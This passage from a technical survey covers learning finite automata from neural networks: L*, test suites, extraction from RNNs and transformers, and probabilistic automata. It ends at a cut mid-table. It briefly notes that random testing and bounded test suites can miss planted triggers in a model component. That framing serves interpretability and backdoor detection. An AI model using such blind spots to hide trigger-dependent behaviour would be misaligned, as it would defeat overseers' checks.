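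Longer queries also take more computation, so Vaandrager and colleagues count the total number of symbols as well, and that total again includes the factor *m*. Models that read from left to right avoid some of this extra computation, because a single forward pass on a long string gives the component's output at every position and so answers the queries on all its prefixes.

### Why L\* needs both kinds of query

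Interpretability researchers often have only a fixed set of passages with recorded activations. Fitting a DFA to such data is hard in general. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) summarises the classical results. Finding the smallest DFA consistent with a set of labelled strings is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that even predicting the labels slightly better than chance can be as hard as breaking basic cryptographic schemes. Their result doesn't require the learner to return a DFA, so it also applies to training a neural network on the passages. The hard cases are automata built to hide a secret, and a typical feature may be far easier to learn, but no efficient method of fitting passages can guarantee success on all DFAs.

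Membership queries alone can take impractically long even when the automaton is small, as Edward Moore illustrated with combination locks. Suppose a feature fires on exactly one string of 20 binary symbols. Its smallest DFA has only 22 states, but each query on a wrong string returns "silent" and eliminates a single candidate. Angluin proves that in the worst case a learner needs $2^{20}-1$ queries, or 1,048,575. For a feature that fires only on one particular text of three GPT-2 tokens, the smallest DFA has five states, but trying all the combinations at a thousand strings per second would take about 4,000 years.

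A single counterexample solves the combination-lock problem because it is the combination. A bare "no" does not help. Angluin's bound also covers equivalence queries that return only that answer, and Wißmann has a machine-checked proof that no learner can succeed with a polynomial number of queries in that setting. Even equivalence queries that return counterexamples are not enough for efficient learning without membership queries.

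Random sampling avoids the bound by giving up certainty of an exact answer. For the lock, Angluin describes a learner that draws random labelled strings and returns the combination if it appears among them. Otherwise it returns any string it hasn't seen. Its answer meets the PAC guarantee, and the number of samples grows only in proportion to the length of the combination. If the combination doesn't appear, the learner has shown only that it is rare under the chosen distribution, which is little help to a researcher looking for a planted trigger.

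The guarantee for L\* with random tests is therefore only as useful as the distribution the tests are drawn from. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for test strings generated by the language model under study. For a single component, the researcher can also use the model's weights to search for counterexamples, which a black-box learner cannot do.

### Test suites that rule out every alternative

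Without further assumptions, no finite set of tests can show that an automaton is right on all strings. If the longest test has *N* symbols, a system can behave as expected for the first *N* symbols and differently afterwards, as Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*.

The W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow developed independently in the 1970s, assumes that the true machine has at most *e* more states than the proposed one. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, write its test suite as

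$$C \cdot \Sigma^{\le e+1} \cdot W.$$

Each test joins one string from each of three sets. *C* contains a string that leads to each state of the proposed automaton, $\Sigma^{\le e+1}$ contains all strings of up to *e* + 1 symbols, and *W* contains enough suffixes to tell any two states apart. If the component passes every test, the strings in *C* must lead to different states of the true machine, because the suffixes in *W* give different results after them. That leaves at most *e* other states, each at most *e* symbols away from a state already reached. Adding one more symbol covers every transition, and the suffixes in *W* check where each transition leads.

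For the newline feature, *C* contains the empty string, n and nn, and *W* contains the empty string and n. With *e* = 0, the suite has 11 distinct strings, the same 11 as in the learner's final table. If the researcher knew that the feature needs at most three states, the second equivalence query would be unnecessary, because the table already rules out every other machine of that size. Allowing for one extra state increases the suite to 23 strings, and each further state roughly doubles it.

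With more symbols, the number of combinations rises much faster. The table shows this number for the same three-state automaton, before removing duplicates, assuming all symbols other than the newline behave alike.

| Extra states allowed | 2 symbols | 100 token classes | 50,257 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 606 | 302,000 |
| 1 | 42 | 60,606 | 15 billion |
| 2 | 90 | 6.1 million | 7.6 × 10¹⁴ |
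| 3 | 186 | 606 million | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Kruger and colleagues consider test suites for more than three extra states infeasible in most cases, and they add that a bound this small is usually unrealistic. Vaandrager and Melse explain that this is because each additional yes-or-no fact a system remembers can double its number of states. For a feature, such a fact might be whether the text has contained a code block or a question mark. A transformer's maximum input length also limits the number of states, but that limit is far too large to help.

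Vaandrager and Melse also prove that the W-method covers more than its inventors claimed. It catches every wrong machine whose states all lie within *e* symbols of a string in *C*, however many states that machine has. With two symbols and *e* = 3, the newline suite covers machines with up to 31 states instead of six. For a component, a limit on distance is a more natural assumption than a limit on the number of states, since it concerns how much text is needed to bring out unexpected behaviour. The guarantee still does not cover a state that the component enters only after a trigger of five ordinary tokens.

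Kruger and colleagues assume instead that, for any two states, some continuation of at most *h* symbols distinguishes them. Their variant of L# then needs no equivalence queries and at most $nk^{h+1}$ membership queries. With 86 states, 100 token classes and *h* = 2, the bound is 86 million queries. More than two thirds of the 46 machines in their benchmark satisfy the assumption with *h* = 2, but those machines model network protocols and bank cards, so the proportion may not carry over to language models.

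Other researchers have made the suites smaller. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) reduces the set of symbols used in the middle part of each test, again assuming a known limit on the number of states. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, design suites around assumptions about the system's structure and let the learner choose among these suites as it runs. Their method learned large industrial systems that earlier methods could not handle, although it gained little on small and medium ones. The smaller suites help to find counterexamples even when the assumptions are false, but passing them then does not prove that the learned model is correct.

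The structure of a transformer sometimes removes the need for a bound on the number of states. If a component provably depends only on the last two tokens, and the tokens fall into 100 classes, a researcher can test all 10,101 strings of up to two classes. For some small components, a solver can check a much larger finite domain without running each input.

### Wrong answers from the teacher

These guarantees assume correct answers to membership queries. Repeating a query helps with rounding errors but not with systematic ones. Systematic errors can arise when researchers save computation by having a language model predict the component's output, or when they want the simple rule behind the component and treat scattered exceptions to that rule as errors.

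Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, study such persistent errors. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether binary strings represent numbers divisible by three, repeating the question 30 times for each string. On several strings, the model was wrong more than half the time. For those strings, taking a majority vote over more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

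Even a few persistent errors can badly distort the automaton that L\* learns. Suppose 1% of the answers depart from a simple rule at random and the table has 100 columns. Two prefixes that belong to the same state will then have different rows about 86% of the time, and L\* will assign them to separate states. The automaton keeps growing as L\* adds states to fit the exceptions.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, CAPAL, tolerates some disagreement between rows. If the teacher gets a share η of the answers wrong, two prefixes that lead to the same state should differ on about 2η(1 − η) of the suffixes, which is 18% for η = 0.1. CAPAL treats them as different states only if they differ on clearly more than that, so it misses small differences. With 200 suffixes and a 5% significance level, the threshold is about 28% disagreement, so CAPAL merges states that truly differ on fewer than about 15%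 of the suffixes. A combination lock differs from the "always silent" machine on far fewer suffixes than that.

CAPAL relies on counterexamples to correct such mistakes, and its convergence proof requires a perfect equivalence oracle. The proof for LearnAnyway, an earlier algorithm from 1997 that uses counterexamples to correct a finite number of wrong answers, also requires one. Neither proof covers a learner that has only random tests.

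A teacher that sometimes gives no answer is easier to build than one that is never wrong. *Learning Regular Sets with an Incomplete Membership Oracle* (Bshouty and Owshanko, 2001) gives an algorithm for learning from such a teacher, again with the help of an equivalence oracle. An experimenter could use it and leave strings unlabelled when their activations are close to the firing threshold, so that rounding errors don't add spurious states to the automaton. The automaton's output on those strings would then be arbitrary, so the declared domain would have to exclude them.

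## Recurrent networks as teachers

Before transformers, recurrent neural networks (RNNs) were the usual choice for processing text. An RNN reads one symbol at a time and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, which it updates by the same rule at every step:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the symbol at step $t$, and $h_t$ holds everything the network retains of the text so far. A classifier maps $h_t$ to accept or reject. An RNN thus works much like a DFA, except that its states are vectors instead of entries in a short list. This makes it an easier subject than a transformer, which has no single vector that carries everything from one step to the next.

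The automata below describe whole networks rather than components, but they show what L\* produces when its teacher has learned a simple rule imperfectly. A trained component may well be such a teacher.

### Grouping hidden states in advance

In the early 1990s, Lee Giles and colleagues extracted automata from RNNs by clustering hidden states and treating each cluster as a DFA state. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) write in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* that this worked very well on networks trained on artificial languages such as the Tomita grammars. Mike Casey later proved that an RNN that robustly learns a regular language must organise its hidden states to match the language's DFA.

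Christian Omlin and Giles described a simple version in 1996. They divided each dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals, cutting the space into boxes. They took one vector from each box and recorded which box the network moved to on each symbol. Their networks had hidden states of eight numbers, so two intervals per dimension gave 256 boxes. With 50 numbers, there would be about $10^{15}$ boxes. Later researchers used clustering methods such as k-means, which need far fewer groups.

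Both approaches fix the groups before extraction starts, and neither corrects a group that combines hidden states that behave differently. Researchers usually repeat the extraction with several settings and keep the automaton that agrees best with the network on test strings. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) avoids choosing groups on a small parity task. It starts with one state for each input sequence and merges two states if, for each possible next symbol, the network moves to the same vector from both.

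### Splitting groups only when necessary

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) used L\* to extract a DFA from a trained RNN. As far as they knew, they were the first to apply exact learning to a trained RNN. The network answered membership queries directly. For equivalence queries, they compared the learner's DFA with a second automaton built by grouping the network's hidden states. They started with very few groups and split one only after finding that it was too coarse.

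The comparison walks through both automata at once. It starts at the network's initial hidden state and the DFA's start state, feeds both the same symbols, and notes which DFA state goes with each group. It does not continue from a group that it has already explored. Two kinds of conflict can stop it:

- The network and the DFA classify the current string differently. The string is a counterexample, and the learner receives it.
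- Two strings lead to the same group but to different DFA states. L\* only proposes minimal DFAs, so some suffix leads to acceptance from one of these states and to rejection from the other. The method appends this suffix to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network disagrees with the DFA on either string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the group is too coarse, and the method splits it.

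The split uses a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points with the widest possible margin. Each split adds exactly one group, and then the walk starts again.

Suppose an RNN has learned the newline rule and accepts strings ending in nn. All its hidden states begin in one group, and L\* first proposes the "always silent" machine. The walk checks the empty string, n and o. All three lead to the same group, so the walk finds no conflict and stops. Based on these checks, it would accept the wrong machine.

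Weiss and colleagues guard against this by supplying one accepted and one rejected string, which the method checks at every equivalence query. Here the accepted string could be nn, which is a counterexample, and L\* then proposes the correct three-state DFA. The walk now finds that the empty string and n share a group but lead to different states, A and B. The suffix n separates those states, and the network, like the DFA, rejects n and accepts nn. The group is therefore too coarse, and the method splits it. If the boundaries fall in the right places, one more split gives state C its own group and the walk ends without a conflict.

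As a second safeguard, the first split divides the hidden states along ten dimensions at once, which creates up to 1,024 groups. When Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) removed these safeguards in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, the DFAs they extracted from ten large networks trained on ten-state languages had only 1.7 states on average and agreed with the networks on about 55% of strings.

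The network confirms every counterexample, so each state of the extracted DFA reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour, but the DFA can still be wrong. Weiss and colleagues write that agreement between the two automata "does not guarantee that R and A are equivalent", where R is the network and A is the learner's DFA. For example, if the newline network also accepted oon by mistake, the learner's table would not contain that string, and the walk would miss it because the hidden state after o falls in the same group as the initial one.

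### Small languages and brackets

In the 2018 experiments, the method recovered the correct DFA for each of the seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds. These languages were too easy to show an advantage, since L\* with up to 1,000 random test strings per equivalence query also recovered all seven in the extended version, in about ten seconds each.

The extended version therefore added 30 random languages with up to ten states and trained 180 networks on them, half GRUs and half LSTMs, the two most common kinds of RNN. Wherever the networks reached 100% test accuracy, the extracted DFAs agreed with them on every sampled string, including strings of 1,000 symbols. The older methods did worse on the larger tasks. The table gives averages for ten LSTMs with a hidden size of 500, each trained on a ten-state language over three symbols.

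| Method | Time | States | Agreement on strings of 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting groups when necessary | 16 s | 10 | 100% |
| k-means clusters | 251 s | 12 | 89% |
| Two intervals per dimension | 503 s, at the time limit | 64,720 | almost no string had a complete path |

K-means did about as well as the new method on GRUs trained on five-state languages, but much worse on LSTMs. Weiss and colleagues do not explain why.

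An experiment with balanced brackets shows more clearly why the choice of equivalence test matters. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of brackets and lower-case letters, with nesting up to 11 deep. No DFA can recognise this language in full, but each DFA that L\* proposed handled one more level of nesting than the last. With 400 seconds per run, the group-splitting method reached depth 8 on both networks, and the final DFAs agreed with them on 99.98% of the training strings. With random tests, the DFAs reached depth 2 and 87% agreement for the GRU, and depth 3 and 94% agreement for the LSTM.

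Random strings rarely contain well-formed nesting. With 28 symbols, the chance that a random string of length four is (()) is one in 614,656. On the GRU, the random sampler took 33 seconds to find a nested counterexample, while the walk found (()) in 1.2 seconds. Random sampling would have the same difficulty with a feature that depends on nested code or quotation marks, unless the experimenter drew test strings from real text that contains them.

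On the GRU, the walk also found a deeply nested string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. After this counterexample, L\* produced a larger DFA that no longer matched balanced brackets up to any fixed depth.

### Why small errors produce large automata

In three further cases, Weiss and colleagues trained networks that made no errors on their training or test strings. Each language has a small DFA, but none of the extractions converged to it within 400 seconds.

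| Language | States in the correct DFA | States in the last extracted DFA | A string the network wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple e-mail addresses | 13 | 134 | 25.net |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters between them | 7 | 118 | aca11 |
| Lists of single-letter items in square brackets | 6 | 441 | [S, |

The walk took 1.6 seconds to find that the e-mail network wrongly accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. A random sampler found no counterexample for this network in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start. K-means clustering returned a DFA that rejected every string.

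Each irregular error adds states because L\* has to describe what the network does, including its mistakes. Suppose 25.net were the e-mail network's only error. The prefixes 2, 25 and 25. would each need a new state, because the continuation that turns each one into 25.net has a different effect after ordinary prefixes. The remaining letters could share states with correct addresses ending in .net. A network with thousands of unrelated errors can therefore need thousands of states, whereas errors that follow a pattern may need only a few.

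The same effect appears in experiments on random ten-state languages. LSTMs with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500 reached average test accuracies of 91%, 99% and 100%. The DFAs extracted from them had 68, 23 and 10 states, although the languages were equally complex. In some runs without tight limits, the DFA grew to more than 30,000 states. Weiss and colleagues therefore stop extraction after a set time or at a set size and return the learner's last DFA.

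Giving the learner more time improves the extracted DFA only a little. For languages over a ten-symbol alphabet, on which small LSTMs reached just 74% test accuracy, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average DFA from 116 to 810 states, but its agreement with the network on long strings rose only from 85% to 90%. The learner spent most of the time filling its table, since the search for a counterexample took less than 1.5 seconds on average.

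For the digit network, L\* proposed the correct seven-state DFA after 9.5 seconds. The walk searched for another 85 seconds before it found that the network accepted aca11. The final DFA had 118 states and agreed with the network on all training strings and on more than 99.9% of random strings. But the seven-state DFA also agreed with the network on all 22,000 training and test strings, because the network had classified them all correctly. Agreement on such data therefore cannot distinguish the intended rule from the rule the network follows.

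Nobody knows in advance the intended rule for a component of a language model. If L\* returns a DFA with hundreds of states, the component may compute something complicated, or it may follow a simple rule with scattered exceptions. The successive hypotheses can help distinguish these cases. A small DFA that remains unchanged through a long search for counterexamples and then grows abruptly suggests a simple rule with exceptions, as in the digit network.

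Weiss and colleagues saw a similar jump in an RNN language model, which predicts the next symbol instead of classifying whole strings. They counted a string as accepted if the model gave at least a chosen probability to each of its symbols and to the end of the string. For a model trained on three kinds of bracket, the 24th hypothesis had 26 states and described correct nesting patterns. The next had 47 states and accepted strings in which the wrong kind of bracket closed a pair. When they instead sampled counterexamples from the model, the first was 57 symbols long, and L\* did not produce another hypothesis within the 400-second limit.

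### Testing without access to hidden states

The group-splitting method needs access to the hidden state, but a method that Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine published in 2018 works on any network because it answers equivalence queries by testing random strings. If L\* finishes, its DFA has the PAC guarantee on the distribution of those strings. L\* may never finish on a network that has learned a non-regular language, so Mayr and Yovine limit the number of states and the length of the queries. A DFA returned at one of these limits has not passed its equivalence test, so the guarantee does not cover it.

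*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) learns automata that read trees instead of strings, so a finite number of states can cover brackets nested to any depth. An earlier version of the method searched an RNN's hidden states for counterexamples. The new version samples random trees, so it needs only the network's accept-or-reject outputs. Its PAC guarantee applies to the distribution over trees.

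Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, describe the winning entry in the TAYSIR competition, whose contestants had to replace trained RNNs and transformers with simple models. They ran L\* and a related algorithm by Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, and looked for counterexamples with software-testing methods, an alternative to random sampling. The Kearns–Vazirani algorithm adds states gradually over many rounds, so it is convenient to stop early when a network has no small DFA.

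Of the 11 networks that classified strings, five behaved like DFAs with two to nine states. Even for these networks, the result depended on the tests. For one network, an eight-state DFA made no errors on the competition's data, but stronger tests led to a ten-state DFA.

An 18-state DFA extracted from another network disagreed with it on only 0.0002% of the hidden evaluation strings. A stronger search then found many counterexamples, which made the DFA much larger. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a regular language imperfectly. The 18-state DFA may explain the intended rule better than the larger one, but it does not fully describe the network.

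The other networks had no small exact DFA. For one, a 200-state DFA had an error rate of 0.12%, and a DFA with 7,708 states reduced it only to 0.075%. For three more, stopping early gave approximations with error rates of at most 0.014%. On the last one, L\* kept running without finding any useful structure. These error rates were measured on the competition's strings, and the method gives no bound on the error for other inputs.

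In the competition's second track, the networks returned numbers between 0 and 1. Muškardin and colleagues sorted the outputs on known strings, divided them into 10 to 200 intervals and learned a Moore machine whose labels were the intervals. To predict a number, the machine returns the average of the outputs in its current interval. The machines had 55 to 1,412 states, and their mean squared errors were below one millionth. An experimenter could treat a feature's activation strength in the same way. More intervals would give finer predictions but require more queries.

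All these methods require a lot of computation when the alphabet is as large as a tokenizer's vocabulary. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles very large and even infinite alphabets by learning automata whose transitions cover sets of symbols. It learns only from recorded runs of the network, so it cannot test a doubtful transition by querying the network with a new string.

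### Automata that predict probabilities

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next symbol. A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) moves between states like a DFA, but each state also has a probability distribution over the next symbol. L\* cannot require the network's distributions after two different prefixes to be exactly equal, because they rarely are.

Weiss and colleagues extended L\* to PDFAs in 2019 by treating two distributions as equal if no probability differs by more than a tolerance *t*. This rule does not produce well-defined groups. With a tolerance of 0.1, a probability of 0.58 matches both 0.50 and 0.66, but those two do not match each other, so the choice of group for the prefix with 0.58 is partly arbitrary. If time runs out, the algorithm connects each missing transition to the known state with the closest distribution, so parts of the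 automaton can be guesses.

Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), in *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models*, solve the grouping problem by requiring a true equivalence relation between distributions. For instance, an experimenter can divide the probabilities into fixed intervals, or treat two distributions as equal if they have the same most likely symbol. The groups are then unambiguous, although two nearly identical probabilities can still fall in different intervals. If the relation produces finitely many classes of prefixes, the algorithm terminates in principle. With random tests, the resulting PDFA then has a PAC guarantee, but only for the distinctions the relation preserves.

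The choice of relation strongly affects the size of the automaton. Mayr and colleagues trained an LSTM on 1,400 short DNA sequences and learned four PDFAs from it:

| What the PDFA has to preserve | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each probability, to within one of ten intervals | 811 | 328 s |
| The ranking of all symbols | 299 | 130 s |
| The most likely symbol | 79 | 66 s |
| Whether A and T together are at least as likely as G and C | 54 | 71 s |

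All four runs finished with ε and δ at 0.05. The test strings came from the LSTM's training data, so the guarantee covers only that data.

Extracting a PDFA from an LSTM trained on computer logs was much harder. Every run reached its 10,000-second limit without passing an equivalence test. With three intervals per probability, the PDFA had 660 states and an error rate of 3% on 1,000 test logs. With ten intervals, it had 7,289 states and an error rate of 62%, because the learner had spent all its time on the first full hypothesis. So a finer description can be less accurate when queries are limited.

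Mayr and colleagues also studied two transformers trained on malicious web requests, one with 27,000 parameters and one with 6.5 million. PDFAs learned from either one still had high error rates after more than three hours. Checking whether the two models always had the same most likely next character was far easier, because a single difference is enough to show that they don't, while a PDFA has to describe a model's behavior on every prefix. Within a 60-second run, the learner found that the models differed on the empty string.

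### Transducers and controllers in 2026

Recent work has moved from automata that only accept or reject strings to finite-state transducers, which also write output as they read. Ginn and colleagues train RNNs on practical language tasks, such as producing the inflected form of a word, and extract transducers from the networks' hidden states. They cluster the hidden states with k-means and then split clusters that contain conflicting transitions, much as Weiss and colleagues do. But they discard conflicting transitions that occur too rarely, whereas a learner like L\* would keep separate states to account for them.

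A penalty added during training discourages small differences between hidden states from growing, so that the network behaves more like a finite-state machine. On word inflection in 22 languages, the extracted transducers' accuracy on new words ranged from 38% to over 99%. In Cebuano, the extracted transducer matched the 86.5% accuracy of a handwritten one, but it had 280 states, while the handwritten one had 30.

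The transducers did worse at predicting pronunciation, where accuracy never exceeded 60%. The letter c sounds different in "cat" and "cent", and a network that reads from left to right has to choose a sound before it sees the next letter. All these figures compare the transducers' output with the correct answers. They do not measure how faithfully the transducers reproduce the networks, and the method guarantees nothing about that.

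Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, obtain much stronger guarantees for networks designed for the purpose. Each network acts as a controller on an unlimited grid. At each step, it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol, moves and updates its hidden state. They trained controllers to imitate the written steps of schoolbook addition and multiplication, and of a program that simulates other computers. A controller trained on 25 examples of binary addition, with numbers of at most three digits, worked in tests on 5,000-digit numbers.

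Papazov and colleagues use two methods to extract a finite-state controller without L\*. The first groups hidden states that lie within a small distance of each other, then merges the resulting states until every transition is unambiguous. If this leads to a contradiction, it halves the distance and starts again. The second applies to networks whose parameters are probabilities. Further training pushes each probability towards 0 or 1, and the extracted controller then takes the most likely option at every step.

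They then prove that the extracted controllers carry out the intended algorithms on inputs of any length. For addition, the algorithm has 11 states and one extracted controller has 22. The proof divides the computation into 27 phases, such as scanning for the plus sign or carrying a one, and lists which states of the two machines correspond in each. Fifty checks then confirm that corresponding states write the same symbol, make the same move and lead to corresponding states. A separate argument shows that the phases cover every valid input, and induction extends the agreement to any number of steps.

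The largest of the eight proofs, for decimal multiplication, covers a controller with 182 states and needs 1,509 checks. GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, Papazov and colleagues verified the arguments, and a program checks the transitions.

Tests alone could not have established this. Papazov and colleagues construct a 14-state controller that reproduces every addition with numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. They also prove that no general procedure can calculate how long the test inputs must be to determine whether two such controllers agree. The trained network has finitely many hidden states because it stores its numbers with finite precision, but even the 11 numbers in the small addition network allow about $10^{106}$ combinations.

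The proofs apply to the extracted controllers. To extend them to the trained networks, Papazov and colleagues need a further condition for each extraction method. For the method that merges nearby hidden states, the condition is that adding more runs of the network never changes the extracted graph. In one experiment, the graph stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports the condition, but a later run could still add a transition.

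For the networks with probabilities, the condition is a numerical inequality. Each state of the extracted controller corresponds to a vector with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Let ε be the largest total deviation of the network's hidden state from the correct vector at any step of any valid run. Let ρ be the largest rounding error in the score of an action, and μ the smallest lead of the correct action over its nearest competitor when the hidden state is exact. The network always takes the same action as the extracted controller if

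$$\varepsilon + 2\rho < \mu.$$

The deviation can reduce the lead by at most ε. Rounding can lower the correct action's score by ρ and raise the competitor's by ρ, which accounts for the factor of two. If the inequality holds, the correct action still has the highest score, so the network and the controller make the same change to the grid and read the same symbol next.

After the additional training, the parameters were within about one millionth of 0 or 1, which leaves a wide margin at any single step. But ε has to cover runs of every length, and small deviations could build up. Some networks took more than 50 million consecutive correct steps when adding 5,000-digit numbers, so any build-up must be slow or absent on those inputs. Papazov and colleagues have not proved a bound for all inputs, so the equivalence of the networks themselves remains conditional.

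## Small transformers trained on regular languages

The group-splitting method of Weiss and colleagues relies on an RNN's hidden state, and a transformer has no equivalent. At each new token, a transformer's attention heads read vectors from all earlier positions, so its future behaviour depends on the whole collection of these vectors, which grows with every token.

A transformer can recognise a regular language without passing a state from one symbol to the next. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that for any DFA and any maximum length, some transformer with one head per layer gives the same answers as the DFA. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the length, because the model combines symbols in pairs, then combines those pairs, and so on. To find the parity of eight symbols, it computes the parities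 of four pairs, then of two blocks of four, then of the whole string. It never computes the parity of the first five symbols, which a DFA would track as its state at that point. An automaton extracted from this model would therefore give the model's answers but misdescribe the steps it takes to reach them.

The models in this section answer directly, without writing out intermediate steps. Transformers that do write out steps can use the written tokens to carry a state forward. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* that such models learn finite-state automata on state-tracking tasks.

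### Two choices of state space

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, supply the missing state by training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer. They then extract a DFA from this network, much as earlier researchers did with ordinary RNNs. Adriaensen and Maene argue that the intermediate network is redundant, since the learner can query the transformer directly and the transformer already produces a vector to group. They use the transformer's activations just before the output layer. In their models, this is one vector of 16 numbers for each prefix, and the group-splitting method runs on these vectors with few changes.

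Unlike an RNN's hidden states, these vectors need not determine how the model responds to later symbols. For example, a transformer that has learned the newline rule should answer "silent" after both the empty text and a single newline, so it could produce the same final vector for both. One more newline makes the feature fire in the second case only. This could not happen in an RNN, because the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the next symbol. With the transformer, the method would find that the two prefixes need different DFA states but fail to split the group, because their vectors are the same.

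How often this happens depends on what the model has to output. In one of Adriaensen and Maene's training tasks, the model outputs the state of the target DFA after every symbol, so prefixes that lead to different states need different final vectors. They expected models that only accept or reject to be harder to work with, because their output does not distinguish between accepting states.

Evidence from another kind of task suggests that the final vector is sometimes enough. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from random processes with hidden states. They looked for the model's "belief state", the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. In some cases they could recover it from the final residual stream. In others it was spread over several layers, so grouping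 only the final vectors would discard part of the information that determines the model's later predictions.

As long as the transformer confirms every counterexample, a poor state space affects only the search, which may stop too early or keep splitting groups until time runs out.

### Is the intermediate network redundant?

In the 2023 TAYSIR competition, Muškardin and colleagues learned automata from the networks' answers alone, without using their hidden states. One of the 11 classifiers listed in *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) was a transformer with a single layer, six heads and width 12, trained on an artificial language over 64 symbols. Muškardin's team learned a two-state DFA for it that made no errors on the hidden evaluation strings. Two other teams also had an error rate of zero on this model. The organisers' baseline, which clusters the hidden states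 of an RNN, has no listed result for it.

A two-state machine is easy to learn. The competition's other transformer was a language model with eight layers and width 256, trained on natural-language data with 33 symbols. Muškardin and colleagues' Moore machine for this model had 1,412 states, the most in its track. Its mean squared error was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, but the outputs are so small that the organisers' simple baseline had an error only 39% larger. Learning from query answers alone therefore gave a rather poor surrogate for the larger model. Nobody has shown that using an intermediate network would have given a better one.

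Zhang, Wei and Sun's own results do little to support their approach. Their automaton for Tomita 5 agrees with the transformer 76% of the time, and the one for Mod 3, a language based on counting modulo three, 69% of the time. These rates may be weak, because an automaton that rejects every string could do almost as well. Tomita 5 contains a quarter of all binary strings if odd and even lengths are equally common, so this one-state automaton would agree with a perfect recogniser 75% of the time. For a language that contains a third of the test strings, it would agree 67% of the time. The same rates would be better evidence on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, but still not strong evidence.

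Some of the extracted automata have about 30 states, whereas no Tomita grammar needs more than five. Their size may reflect imperfect training as much as the transformer architecture, since Weiss and colleagues found that RNNs that fail to generalise also yield large DFAs.

The Parity row is unusual because the DFA matches the transformer at 0.996, while the intermediate network matches the transformer at only 0.499, which is about chance. If both figures refer to the same strings, the DFA and the intermediate network can agree on at most 50.3% of them. The DFA differs from the transformer on 0.4% of the strings, and on the rest it agrees with the intermediate network exactly when the transformer does. So this DFA cannot describe the intermediate network.

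One possible explanation is that the transformer answered the membership queries, in which case L\* learned from it directly and the failed imitation did not affect the result. The two rates may also come from different test strings, or one of them may be a mistake. If the first explanation is right, the row supports Adriaensen and Maene's objection, since extraction succeeded with an intermediate network that had learned nothing useful. The row doesn't show that the transformer had learned Parity, because the 0.996 measures the DFA against the model rather than against the language.

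On this evidence, the objection holds for small models. An intermediate RNN could still help where the transformer's final vectors leave out too much, because an RNN has a true state that the search can use. But counterexamples found with the RNN would have to be checked on the transformer, and any errors the RNN makes in imitating the transformer would add to the extraction error.

### What one-layer models learned

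Adriaensen and Maene trained very small models, with one layer, width 16 and four heads, on strings of length 32 and tested them on strings of length 100. In the revised version of September 2025, the method returned the exact target machine within a fraction of a second for languages that the model had learned well. The extraction timed out where the model failed to generalise.

The first version of the paper examines more closely how the training data shape the machine. Its first experiment trained the models only on strings that belong to the language. After each symbol, the model had to mark whether a 0, a 1 and the end of the string could each come next. The extracted Moore machines have these three marks as their labels.

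For several languages, the extracted machine had one state fewer than the target. It lacked the dead state, which Adriaensen and Maene call the garbage state. No prefix of a valid string reaches this state, so a model trained only on valid strings never learns what to do there.

Brackets of depth one show the effect, with 0 as the opening bracket and 1 as the closing one. The target machine has three states:

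| State | What may come next | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 or the end | Open | Garbage |
| Open | 1 | Garbage | Closed |
| Garbage | nothing | Garbage | Garbage |

The machine that L\* extracted from all three trained models has no garbage state, and a forbidden symbol does not change its state. In the string 001, for example, the second 0 is forbidden. The target machine moves to the garbage state on that symbol and stays there, while the extracted machine remains in Open, moves to Closed on the 1, and marks the end of the string as allowed.

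The new machine is also easier for a transformer to follow. A 0 now always leads to Open and a 1 to Closed, so the latest symbol alone determines the state. To follow the original rule, the model would have to check that the symbols had alternated from the start.

### How sequence accuracy hides the missing state

Earlier studies often scored such models by sequence accuracy. Under this measure, a model accepts a string if it marks each symbol as allowed before reading it and marks the end as allowed after the last symbol. The model above marks the second 0 of 001 as forbidden, so it gets credit for rejecting the string regardless of its later marks.

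A stricter test compares the marks at every position. Adriaensen and Maene used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model makes a wrong mark or misses a right one. For each language, the table shows the average over three models on random strings of about 100 symbols.

| Language | States in the target | States extracted | Sequence accuracy | F1 against the target | F1 against the extracted machine |
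|---|---|---|---|---|---|
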